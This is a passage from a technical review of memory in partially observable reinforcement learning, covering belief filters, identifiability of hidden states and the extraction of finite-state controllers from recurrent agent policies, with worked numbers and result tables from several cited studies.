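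Covering the belief space with equal balls can also take many more points than a plan needs. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.95, and the permitted error is 1 in a total discounted reward of up to 20. The first theorem of Hsu and colleagues then requires a radius of about 0.0007, so covering all beliefs about just two hidden states takes about 1,500 points. The plan graph for the original Tiger problem, which also has two hidden states, has only a handful of nodes.

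No choice of boundaries helps when the action varies continuously with the hidden state. A drone that adjusts its thrust to its payload and to the wind in three directions responds to four hidden numbers. If each combination requires a different thrust, the number of categories again depends on the accuracy the reader wants. At a radius of 0.05, the grid has 160,000 cells.

Many small discrete facts cause the same growth in the number of categories. If a delivery robot must remember which of 20 doors are locked, and each door affects its route, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The robot may encounter only a few dozen of these in its usual building, and a graph of those would be small and accurate. But if someone locks a different set of doors, the graph may have no node for that combination.

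## Why is a continuous or many-dimensional hidden state hard to estimate?

An agent with enough categories still has to infer from its observations which one applies. The exact method, the Bayes filter, updates the agent's belief by Bayes' rule after every step. This takes a lot of computation when there are many hidden states, and for most continuous hidden states the result has no closed-form expression. Agents therefore approximate the filter or learn a substitute, and either choice affects what a person can later read from the agent's memory.

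### The Bayes filter

Arcieri and colleagues split the filter into a prediction and a correction. The prediction uses the action $a_t$ but ignores the new observation:

$$\tilde b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The correction is the rest of Bayes' rule: the filter multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the new observation and rescales the results.

With $n$ hidden states, the prediction adds up $n$ terms for each of $n$ possible new states, so it takes $n^2$ multiplications. For the 870 states of Tag this is about 757,000, which a computer does almost instantly. The 160,000-cell grid needed for four hidden numbers at a radius of 0.05 takes about 26 billion at every step. The filter can skip impossible transitions, which often avoids most of the computation. But it still has to store one probability per cell, which takes about 4 terabytes for the grid with eight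 hidden numbers.

For a continuous hidden state, the sum becomes an integral:

$$\tilde b_{t+1}(s') = \int p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)\, ds$$

Filtering requires computing this integral for every possible $s'$, then another integral to rescale the result. In the linear case with normally distributed noise, a short formula called the Kalman filter gives the new mean and covariance.

Even a small departure from these conditions makes the formula fail. Suppose a sledge crosses either ice or snow at each step, keeping 90% of its speed on ice and 50% on snow, plus some normally distributed noise. An agent that can't see the surface starts with a single bell curve as its belief about the speed. After one step, its exact belief is a mixture of two bell curves, one for each surface. Each further step doubles the number of curves, so after 20 steps the mixture has about a million. If the dynamics are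 also nonlinear, the parts of the mixture are no longer bell curves, and there is usually no formula for the exact belief.

### Particle filters

A particle filter replaces the formula with a finite sample of guesses, called particles. Each particle is one possible hidden state with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter in a task called Ant Tag, where a simulated walking robot has to find and touch a moving target that it sees only at close range. The filter keeps 100 possible positions of the target and updates them in three steps.

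1. Propagate: the filter moves every particle according to the target's own random rule of motion.
2. Reweight: it multiplies each weight by a factor that reflects how well the particle explains the latest observation. A sighting favours the particles close to it. If the robot sees nothing, the filter multiplies the weights of all particles within visible range by 0.1, because the robot would probably have seen a target there.
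3. Resample: after several rounds, a few particles hold most of the weight. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, measures this. It is 100 when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. When it drops below 50, the filter replaces some of the particles with copies of heavier ones and moves the copies slightly so that they differ.

Unlike the points of a fixed grid, the particles move as the belief changes, so the filter uses little computation on regions that the observations have ruled out. It can also represent two separate possibilities at once.

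The method still works poorly in many dimensions. Suppose the particles are spread evenly over a unit cube with $d$ dimensions, and one observation narrows each hidden variable to a tenth of its range. A particle is kept only if it falls within the narrowed range in every dimension, which has probability $0.1^d$.

| Hidden numbers ($d$) | Average survivors out of 1,000 particles | Particles needed for 100 survivors |
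|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 8 | 0.00001 | 10 billion |

With four hidden numbers and 1,000 particles, there is a 90% chance that no particle survives. Resampling can't fix this because it only copies existing particles.

The difficulty depends on how much an observation narrows the belief. If it narrows only two of the eight numbers, one particle in a hundred survives, however uncertain the other six remain. A series of weak observations is also easier to handle than a single sharp one, if the particles spread out again between observations. But when a filter receives precise information about many unknown quantities at once, the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Gupta and colleagues don't test this case. They use tasks whose hidden positions lie on a line or a plane, and leave higher-dimensional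 problems to future work.

### From particles to a fixed list of numbers

A policy network can't easily use a set of particles, because shuffling the particles leaves the belief unchanged, but an ordinary network would treat the shuffled list as a new input. Gupta and colleagues therefore compare encoders that turn the weighted set into a fixed-length list that doesn't depend on the particles' order. They test each encoder with the same particle filter and reinforcement learning algorithm.

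The simplest encoder that Gupta and colleagues use computes the mean and covariance of the particles. Others are neural networks that produce 64 numbers. Deep Sets processes each particle separately and takes a weighted sum of the results, while the Set Transformer also compares particles with each other. Gupta and colleagues train these networks either from reward alone or in two stages, where the encoder first learns to reconstruct the particles or to predict a label they consider relevant to the task.

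The table gives success rates in percent for four of the eight tasks, each averaged over five training runs. In the last two columns, the encoder stays fixed once reinforcement learning begins.

| Task | Mean and covariance | Set Transformer, reward alone | Set Transformer, reconstruction first | Set Transformer, task label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag | 55 | 87 | 79 | 87 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 29 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
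| Odd–Even | 31 | 22 | 62 | 87 |
| Faint Beacon | 13 | 12 | 13 | 88 |

In Hideout Ant Tag, the target hides in one of two arrangements of dens, and the dens of the other arrangement are deadly. Gupta and colleagues placed the dens so that both arrangements produce the same mean and covariance. A policy that receives only these statistics can't tell the arrangements apart, which explains its 29%. In Odd–Even, the agent has to name a hidden integer between 1 and 50 from noisy observations that always have the same parity as the integer. The belief has gaps at every second number, which a mean and covariance don't capture.

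Faint Beacon requires the agent to find the one survivor out of five whose radio transmits least often. An encoder trained to reconstruct the particles did no better than walking to a random survivor, which would succeed 20% of the time. Training the encoder to predict the right survivor's location raised the success rate to 88%. However, this training requires someone to know in advance what the decision depends on and to have the correct answers.

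A badly chosen label can also lower performance. In Lantern Ant Tag, which shortens the range at which the robot sees the target, Deep Sets succeeded 59% of the time when trained from reward alone, but only 30% when it was first trained to predict the target's position and then kept fixed. Gupta and colleagues argue that such losses occur because a single predicted position leaves out uncertainty, and a robot that has to search needs to know where else the target might be.

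People can easily read the particles by plotting them on a map. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone investigating a failure could then check whether the belief was wrong or the policy made a poor decision. But the policy acts on the 64 numbers, and training doesn't assign a meaning to any one of them. Two beliefs that look quite different on the map may produce almost the same list, as they do for the mean and covariance in Hideout Ant Tag. The map therefore shows what information went into the encoder, but not how the policy used it.

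### Learning the filter from data

Both filters so far need the transition and observation probabilities. The Deep Belief Markov Model, which Arcieri and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns substitutes for them from recorded actions and observations. One neural network performs the prediction step and another performs the correction. A third gives the probability of an observation for a hidden state sampled from the belief. Training maximises

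$$\sum_t \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim b_t}\big[\log p(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1})\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t \,\|\, \tilde b_t)\Big)$$

The first term rewards beliefs that account for the observations. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the corrected belief $b_t$ is from a prediction $\tilde b_t$ made without observations. This term trains the prediction network to learn how the hidden state changes.

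Arcieri and colleagues tested the model on maintenance problems, with actions chosen at random. Two of the problems have discrete hidden states, so the researchers could compare the learned belief with the exact one. The first is a bridge with five possible conditions and three possible observations, and the second is a railway track with four conditions and a continuous sensor signal. The table shows how accurately, in percent, each belief identified each true condition.

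| Problem | Exact belief | Learned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 96, 36, 47, 7, 99 | 80, 26, 61, 0, 100 |
| Railway | 93, 88, 76, 89 | 80, 48, 61, 67 |

On the bridge, the learned belief was nearly as informative overall as the exact one. Neither could reliably identify the fourth condition, so the observations must contain too little information about it. A graph could have a node for this condition, but the agent's best guess would hardly ever be that node. On the railway, the learned belief was clearly worse than the exact one in all four conditions.

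In the third problem, the condition is a single continuous number and the belief is a normal distribution. After a few rounds of training, the mean of the learned belief was closer to the true condition than the raw observations were. It eventually also beat an ensemble Kalman filter that used 1,000 particles and the true model of the problem. The spread of the learned belief was realistic. The exact belief is not available for this problem, so it is unknown how much better an ideal filter would have done.

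Arcieri and colleagues say that their model scales naturally to many dimensions, but every continuous hidden state in these tests is a single number. They also chose the normal distribution themselves. It can't represent two separate possibilities, such as heaven on the left or heaven on the right, though they note that the model could use mixtures instead.

The Deep Belief Markov Model outputs a probability for each condition or a mean and a spread, which is much easier to read than a 64-number code. But the rule that turns one belief into the next is inside its networks, and the model has no equivalent of a transition graph, which shows that rule as arrows.

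### Why categorical memory is hard to train

Nishimori and colleagues let the agent learn a categorical internal state from reward instead of computing a belief. Neural networks normally learn by using gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the result. Unlike continuous memory, a sampled categorical state doesn't change gradually, so there is no such change for a gradient to measure. Suppose the network gives two internal states probabilities of 0.600 and 0.400, and the agent samples one of them. If a parameter change raises the first probability to 0.601, the sampled state almost always stays the same, and otherwise it jumps to the other one.

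Continuous variables can avoid this problem. *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (Lee, Nagabandi et al., 2019) uses normally distributed latent variables and samples them with the reparameterisation trick, $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that doesn't depend on the network. If $\mu$ rises by 0.001, so does $z$, so the gradient can pass through the sample.

For categorical states, Nishimori and colleagues use the score function, which is the gradient of the log probability of the sampled choice. Multiplying it by the total reward gives an estimate that is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose that two internal states are equally likely, that choosing one of them raises the total reward by 0.1 on average, and that everything else in the episode makes the total vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For the parameter that sets the log-odds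 of this choice, the estimate from one episode has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. The agent has to average 1,600 episodes before the mean is twice the standard error. If the parameter governs 20 such choices per episode and only one of them matters, the agent needs 32,000 episodes. Subtracting a prediction of the reward reduces only the variation that the agent can predict.

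The same estimate makes it easy for categories to go unused. Let $p_k$ be the probability of internal state $k$, $\theta_k$ the network output that raises it, $Q_k$ the expected reward after choosing it, and $\bar Q$ the average over all internal states. For a single choice, the exact gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = p_k\,(Q_k - \bar Q)$$

A state with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets a gradient 100 times smaller than an equally good state with a probability of 0.1. The agent also rarely practises acting in the rare state, so $Q_k$ tends to stay low, which lowers the probability further. Extra categories can thus remain in the network without becoming useful. The Tiger agent had ten internal states, but the rule that Nishimori and colleagues read from its graph needs only three.

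The lack of distance between categories also slows learning. An agent with continuous memory that learns to fly with a payload of 1 kilogram will usually behave sensibly at 1.1 kilograms, because similar inputs to a network tend to give similar outputs. If the two payloads belong to different categories, the network can still share what it learns about the current observation between them, but it has to learn the effect of each category from visits to that category. With 160,000 categories, a million steps give an average of only about six visits to each.

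Reward provides little information for training any kind of memory, including continuous memory. Lee and colleagues therefore train their latent variables to predict observations, so the network can learn before the agent has had any success. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (Islam and Huber, 2026) describes how this can fail. If each image shows nearly everything, the model can rely on the current image, and the part that should predict the future receives almost no useful gradient. Islam and Huber hid random parts of the images during training. Planning with the learned model then improved on three of four control tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth.

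### What the data can determine

More data and better training would reduce these problems, but some questions about a hidden state cannot be answered from data. A latent variable is identifiable if the probabilities of all possible observations determine it. If two different descriptions of the hidden state give the same probabilities, no amount of observation can distinguish them.

Discrete states always have one such ambiguity, because their labels are arbitrary. In Tiger, swapping the labels "1" and "2" for the two sides changes no prediction. Arcieri and colleagues mention the same effect for the bridge, where the network might use any of its five labels for the best condition. This does little harm to an explanation, because a person can look at what happens in each state and then name it.

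With continuous variables, the ambiguity is more serious. Suppose a model describes a robot's position by two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. Another model could use $u = x + y$ and $v = x - y$, and convert back to $x$ and $y$ to make predictions. Both models fit the data equally well, but neither $u$ nor $v$ alone gives the robot's east–west position. Any other invertible change of coordinates would also preserve the fit, including one that bends the axes. Without further assumptions, a single entry of a learned continuous vector therefore need not mean anything.

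Requiring the entries to be independent and normally distributed doesn't solve this. If $x$ and $y$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are the coordinates after any rotation. Rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre also preserves the distribution, but makes each new coordinate a nonlinear function of both old ones.

Information about units or the observation process can remove some of the ambiguity. In Arcieri and colleagues' continuous problem, each observation is the true condition plus noise, so it has the same units as the condition. This probably helped the network learn a belief on the right scale, although a network could have doubled the scale internally and still made the same predictions.

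### When discrete states cannot be told apart

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, show that relabelling is not the only ambiguity for discrete states. They start from a predictive state representation, a vector that a model updates with a matrix $M^{ao}$ after each action $a$ and observation $o$. If $T^a$ contains the transition probabilities and $O^{ao}$ the observation probabilities, then under their conditions

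$$M^{ao} = P\,O^{ao}\,T^a\,P^{-1}$$

for some unknown invertible matrix $P$. When the model multiplies several of these matrices to predict a sequence, each $P^{-1}$ cancels the next $P$. The vector can therefore predict every observation correctly although its entries are not probabilities of hidden states.

To find $P$, Shaw and colleagues use the fact that each $O^{ao}$ is diagonal. Their method separates two states if their observation probabilities differ under at least one action whose transition matrix is invertible. In Tiger, listening is such an action, so the method can recover the full model. States that no such action separates stay in one group, and the method recovers only the total probability of each group.

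Shaw and colleagues' example of two indistinguishable POMDPs has three states in a row and three actions. "Float" moves the system at random and always gives the same observation. "Sense" shows whether the system is at the left end and leaves it where it is. "Reset" gives the same information and moves the system to the left end. The two POMDPs differ only in the probabilities for "float". The probabilities for version B below follow from Shaw and colleagues' transformation, with two labels exchanged so that the states line up.

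| "Float" starts from | Version A: left, middle, right | Version B: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.400, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.526, 0.074 |
| Middle | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| Right | 0.000, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.000, 0.526, 0.474 |

In both versions, the probability of the left end after a reset is 0.400 after one "float", 0.410 after two and 0.314 after three. The versions always agree on this probability, and it is the only one that affects an observation, so no experiment with these actions can show which version is real. Version B's middle state behaves exactly like a mixture of 95% of version A's middle state and 5% of its right state.

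Graphs of the two versions would have the same three nodes and arrows, but different probabilities on the arrows. The data support the claim that the system is no longer at the left end, but not a particular probability that it is now in the middle. This makes no difference for prediction, but it matters to someone who wants to reward the agent for reaching the middle, or to explain an action by the agent's belief that it is there.

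Good predictions are weak evidence that a model has found the right hidden states. Shaw and colleagues tested expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating the hidden states and the model. It consistently settled on models that predicted the observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. Their own method avoids this on small problems, but it needs a table of action and observation sequences whose size grows exponentially with sequence length. Sequences of up to seven steps were not enough to capture a maze with 14 states.

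A programmer can read the internal state of an agent like that of Nishimori and colleagues at every step, so only the label a person gives that state is uncertain. The label "Heaven is on the left" is a claim about the environment, which anyone can check against the true state in a simulator. With a real machine whose hidden state nobody can inspect, the same graph could accurately describe the agent's memory while its labels implied more about the environment than the observations can support.

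## What happens when a trained agent's continuous memory is cut into discrete states?

Nishimori and colleagues built categories into their agent before they trained it. For harder tasks, researchers usually give an agent a recurrent network with a memory vector, because continuous memory is easier to train. To draw such an agent as a graph, they have to divide its memory into discrete states after training. Researchers have done this for agents trained on video games, simulated machines and large planning problems, and the resulting graphs have from one state to well over a thousand.

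Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced the method that much of the later work starts from. They suspected that a memory vector often stores a few discrete facts in continuous form. If so, rounding the vector might expose those facts without changing what the agent does. Training a network with discrete memory from scratch was impractical because they never got one to play Atari games well.

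### Rounding a memory vector

Koul and colleagues call their method quantised bottleneck insertion. The bottleneck is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. An encoder $E$ turns the memory vector $x$ into $B$ numbers between −1 and 1. A rounding step replaces each of them with −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the memory vector from the result:

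$$b(x) = D(\text{quantise}(E(x)))$$

A second autoencoder does the same for the features the network computes from each image. Without it, the machine would have no finite list of observations.

Rounding blocks gradients much as sampling a category does, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value the same. For example, 0.40 and 0.41 both round to 0. Koul and colleagues use the straight-through gradient, which is calculated as if rounding had left the number unchanged, although the network still rounds when it computes its output. If the decoder would do better with a larger value, training raises the 0.40 until it passes 0.5 and rounds to 1. The gradient is not the true one, but it worked well here. The autoencoder also has an easier task than an agent that learns categories from reward, because its output can be compared with the original memory vector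 at every step.

The usual function for keeping a number between −1 and 1 is tanh, which is steepest at zero, so an encoder that uses it rarely settles on the middle level. Koul and colleagues replaced it with

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which is flat at zero. With this function, inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 round to 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

The whole procedure has four steps.

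1. Run the trained agent and record its memory vectors and image features. For Atari, Koul and colleagues let the agent play normally for a random number of steps and then made 30% of its choices random, so that the recordings would include less common situations.
2. Train the two autoencoders on the recordings.
3. Insert them into the network, so that every memory vector and every set of features passes through the rounding step before the network uses it.
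4. If the score drops, fine-tune the altered network by training it to reproduce the original network's action probabilities. This was more stable than training it to copy only the chosen action.

A bottleneck with $B$ units has $3^B$ possible codes. Koul and colleagues used bottlenecks of 64 or 128 units for the Atari agents, whose memory vectors had 32 numbers. A 64-unit bottleneck allows about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, but no agent used more than 2,621. The size of the machine therefore depends on which memory states the agent reaches during play, and hardly at all on how many codes are available.

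### From codes to a Moore machine

To extract the machine, Koul and colleagues run the altered network and number every distinct memory code and observation code. They then fill in a table with a row for each memory code and a column for each observation code, where each entry is the memory code that came next. The network chooses its action from the memory code alone, so each row also has an action. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed output, here the action. Such a machine needs at least one state for each action the agent takes, even if the agent remembers nothing. Nishimori and colleagues' policy also receives the current observation directly, so one internal state can go with several actions.

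Minimisation then shrinks the table. Two states can merge if they have the same action and every observation leads them to states that can also merge. Observations with identical effects merge too.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on small tasks where they knew the correct machine. In one, the agent has to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of each, which takes four states. With 16 bottleneck units, the rounded network used 316 memory codes, which minimisation reduced to the correct four states. With 8 units, accuracy fell to 96% and minimisation left 115 states. In another task, the agent has to infer a changing hidden mode by combining observations with a count of the steps. Three of four bottleneck settings gave the correct 10-state machine, while the fourth gave a 50-state machine with 98% accuracy. A few rounding errors can therefore make a machine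 many times larger, because minimisation preserves the machine's behaviour, including its errors.

### Six Atari games

Nobody knew the correct machine for the Atari agents. The table gives the range of results over four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
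| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The most striking success is Pong, where the machine has three states, the fewest that can produce all three of the agent's actions. The current observation alone determines the next state, so this agent doesn't need its memory. The Freeway and Bowling machines have the opposite structure, with only one observation symbol. Regardless of what is on the screen, the Freeway agent always moves up, and the Bowling agent performs a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this is hard to notice by watching the Bowling agent play.

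In Breakout the rounded agent reached at most 423 points, a little over half of the original score, and in Space Invaders it lost at least a fifth of the original score. Minimisation did not change any score, so the loss came from the rounding. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reproduced badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the agent must press the fire button to continue, but the rounded agent doesn't, and the game times out.

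Adding categories did not solve this problem, as the Breakout agent scored 377 or 379 with 128 memory units, less than with 64. An autoencoder learns to keep its average error low, so a situation that occurs once in 2,000 steps has little effect on its training, even if the rest of the game depends on it. The recordings included 30% random actions to help with such cases, but that wasn't enough here.

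### What minimisation merges

Minimisation reduced one of the Pong machines from 380 states to 4, but part of the reduction comes from missing data rather than from the agent itself. The machine's table has 380 rows for states and 374 columns for observations, or about 142,000 entries. If the agent meets only one or two different observations in each state, more than 99% of the entries are blank. The minimisation algorithm treats a blank as compatible with anything. Suppose that states A and B both move the paddle up, and that the agent has met only observation 1 in A and only observation 2 in B. The algorithm can merge A and B because nothing in the recordings contradicts the merge. The merged state then has a rule for both observations, although the recordings don't show what the network would do if it met observation 2 in state A.

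Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the small machines were hard to learn from for a related reason. Minimisation merges whatever states it can without changing the actions, regardless of what those states mean to a person. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, a single state of the minimised machine has outgoing branches for four very different scenes: the start of the game, a quiet moment in the middle, a moment with a ghost close by, and a nearly empty board at the end.

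They therefore start from the large machine and simplify only how it is drawn:

- A series of states with no branches becomes one dotted arrow, labelled with its length.
- A loop that the agent passes through only once per visit is unrolled into such a series.
- Several arrows between the same two states become one arrow, labelled with the number of observations it stands for.
- The periods at the start and end of a game in which actions have no effect become a single arrow.

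The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. In Pong, only one decision point remained, which the agent reaches once per round. To find out what the agent reacts to there, Danesh and colleagues compared pairs of images that led to different branches and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference. The images were almost identical, but the ball starts from a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each.

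This choice did not look useful, so the researchers tested it by functional pruning. The procedure goes through the decision points and removes their branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the agent would have taken the removed branch, it has to take the most common one instead. If the agent's score stays within a set tolerance, the branch stays removed. Otherwise, it is restored. Pruning can change what the agent does, so the pruned machine no longer describes the original agent exactly, but it shows which reactions to observations the agent needs to maintain its score.

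In all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none. Agents trained with a different learning algorithm gave the same result. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game, and an agent could succeed by repeating a memorised sequence.

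This makes the Atari results much weaker as evidence about hidden states. If every episode unfolds the same way, the hidden part of the environment's state at any given step is always the same, so the agent has nothing to infer. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states, 1,270 observations and no decision points even before pruning, so it is essentially a list of what happened in one game.

### Tasks with some randomness

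Danesh and colleagues also tested three control tasks in which episodes differ. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm up to a given height. In Lunar Lander, it fires one of three engines, or none, to land a vehicle. The table gives the number of states, with the score in brackets.

| Task | Extracted machine | After functional pruning | After minimisation |
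|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 (500) | 4 (500) | 3 (500) |
| Acrobot | 12 (−77.1) | 4 (−80.7) | 3 (−80) |
| Lunar Lander, smaller observation code | 1,426 (180.4) | 1,387 (172.2) | 41 (165) |
| Lunar Lander, larger observation code | 1,389 (204.9) | 1,321 (197.3) | 19 (147) |

The pruned CartPole machine is easy to follow. It mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, and the switch back depends on both velocity and angle. The Acrobot machine reverses its torque in time with the arm's swing. In both cases, a person can plot the continuous observations at a decision point and see the boundary between the agent's choices.

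In Lunar Lander, 184 of the 195 decision points survived pruning in the first machine, and 230 of 249 in the second. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions, such as firing one engine or another at the start to correct a sideways drift, but could not concisely describe the whole machine. Minimising the second machine produced a graph of 19 states but lowered the score by 28%. The blank entries are a likely reason. New episodes of Lunar Lander keep producing combinations that the recordings lack, which never happens in a deterministic game, and the merged states then apply rules that the network never used.

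These tasks show that a few categories can sometimes group continuous observations well, but they don't test a continuous hidden state. The agent receives the relevant positions or angles and the velocities, so it has little need to estimate anything from the past.

Danesh and colleagues then tried the method on Atari games with randomness, where it often failed to produce a machine they could analyse. Different episodes shared some discrete states, but most of the states in each episode appeared in no other. They offer two explanations. Their method may be inadequate, for instance because the autoencoders give different codes to memory vectors that play the same role in the network. Or the network may have memorised many action patterns and follow whichever one best matches the latest observations. A better way of rounding could still find a small machine if the first explanation is right,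 but if the second is right, no small machine would describe the agent accurately.

### Setting the number of states in advance

Researchers can fix the number of memory states first and then measure how much performance is lost. Hudák and colleagues do this in LEXPOP, a system for planning in large POMDPs. They train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, then build a finite-state controller that imitates it. Their controllers are stochastic, so each rule gives probabilities for the actions and for the next memory node.

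They compare two ways of building the controller. The first, an existing algorithm called Alergia, arranges the recorded histories in a tree that branches wherever two histories differ. It then merges points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between the actions that follow them. The second, which they call SIG, trains a new network to predict the original network's actions. The new network must pass its memory through a layer that chooses one of $N$ nodes, and the researcher sets $N$.

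SIG replaces the straight-through gradient with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Let $p$ be the list of scores for the $N$ nodes and $g$ a list of random numbers from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The layer outputs

$$y = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{p+g}{\tau}\right)$$

where softmax turns the list into positive numbers that add up to 1. At a high temperature $\tau$ the output is a blend of several nodes, and a small change in $p$ changes it smoothly, so gradients can pass through. As training lowers $\tau$, the output approaches a random choice of a single node. Hudák and colleagues prefer this to three-level units because the number of nodes no longer grows exponentially with the number of units, and because the memory can change at random.

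The controller's great advantage over the network is that its value can be calculated exactly, while the network's is estimated from simulated runs. Each pair of environment state and memory node becomes one state of a Markov chain, and a program called Storm solves the equations for the expected reward. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over the middle half of ten runs. Higher values are better.

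| Task | Environment states | Observations | Network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network, larger version | 117,000 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
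| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Three nodes are enough to keep nearly all of the network's value, even with half a million environment states. Hudák and colleagues set three as the maximum, so the result doesn't show that any of these tasks needs three. It does show that a much smaller controller can replace a policy trained in a large, random environment. This makes the first explanation for the stochastic Atari results more plausible, though they did not test Atari agents. A controller can also only be as good as the network it copies. For comparison, a planner that works directly from the model reached −36.91 on Rocks.

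These controllers can still be hard to read when they have few nodes, because much of the policy's complexity has moved into the response to observations. The action depends on both the node and the observation, so the Evade controller, with three nodes and 158,000 observations, may need 474,000 rules. The method also assumes a finite set of observations, and the exact calculation needs a finite model of the environment. For a continuous hidden state, someone would first have to divide the state space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

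Three nodes were not enough for every task. In a second set of experiments, a single policy had to work across a family of environments with no input identifying the current one. One task, avoid-large, has 7,056 versions, 45,000 environment states and only 11 observations. On this task, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved, even though the controllers could use up to ten nodes.

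To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layer from SIG, and the imitating network, now with a continuous memory, matched the original. They conclude that the limit on memory caused the loss, not the way they trained the imitator. The comparison is good evidence that discrete memory is the problem, but it removes both the maximum of ten nodes and the difficulty of training a layer that selects among them. A run with 100 nodes would help to separate these two effects.

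### When the extracted machine is exactly right

LEXPOP calculates how well a controller performs, but two controllers can earn the same reward by following different rules. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted machines that provably follow the same rules as a known algorithm. Their agents move over a grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time, to add or multiply numbers or to simulate other computer programs. The agents learn without reinforcement learning, from recordings of an expert's observations and actions that leave out its internal states.

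The first of the two extraction methods groups memory vectors by distance:

1. Run the trained agent and record its memory vectors.
2. Link any two vectors that are closer than a distance $\varepsilon$, and treat each linked group as one state.
3. If the same state and symbol lead to several groups, merge those groups.
4. If a group contains different actions for the same symbol, halve $\varepsilon$ and start again.

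The second method uses a network whose memory updates are tables of probabilities. After normal training, Papazov and colleagues add a penalty of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ for each list of probabilities $p$ in the tables. The penalty is zero only when one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. They increase its weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ over 5,000 training updates, by which time one probability in each list is close to 1, and then keep only the most probable entry in each list.

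For binary addition, the expert's algorithm has 11 states. The first method produced a machine with 22 states and the second produced one with 17, and both carry out the algorithm correctly for numbers of any length. For binary multiplication, the expert's algorithm has 32 states, and the two methods produced machines with 61 and 52. So neither the task nor the algorithm fixes the number of states in a graph. Papazov and colleagues also minimise more cautiously than Koul and colleagues. They merge two states only if both have a recorded transition for the same symbols, so a missing transition never counts as agreement. This reduced their largest machine only from 195 states to 182.

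The proofs cover every valid input, which no amount of testing could do. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty machines that agree with the expert on all inputs up to the training length but stop too early on longer ones. They also proved that no general method can calculate how long the test inputs would have to be. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, generated the correctness proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them.

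The proofs apply to the extracted machines. With the first method, Papazov and colleagues can extend them to the neural networks only by assuming that further runs would never change the graph. This assumption has much less support for decimal multiplication, where the graph was still changing around run 1,870 of 2,000, than for binary addition, where it stopped changing after the first few of 100 runs.

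These tasks are nearly ideal for extraction because an exact finite machine exists for each of them. The tasks use only a few symbols, the environment is deterministic, and the grid stores the growing part of the calculation, so the agent itself needs only a finite memory.

### An underwater platform with a continuous hidden state

Conditions are far less favourable in *A²* (Lu and Liu, 2019), where the agent controls a simulated underwater platform that has to stay in place while the water pushes it around. The push in each of the three directions follows a sine wave with its own amplitude, period and phase, so nine hidden numbers describe the disturbance in an episode. The agent observes only the platform's position and velocity. At its peak, the push exceeds the strongest available thrust by 30% to 50%, so the platform inevitably drifts and the agent has to anticipate how the push will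 change.

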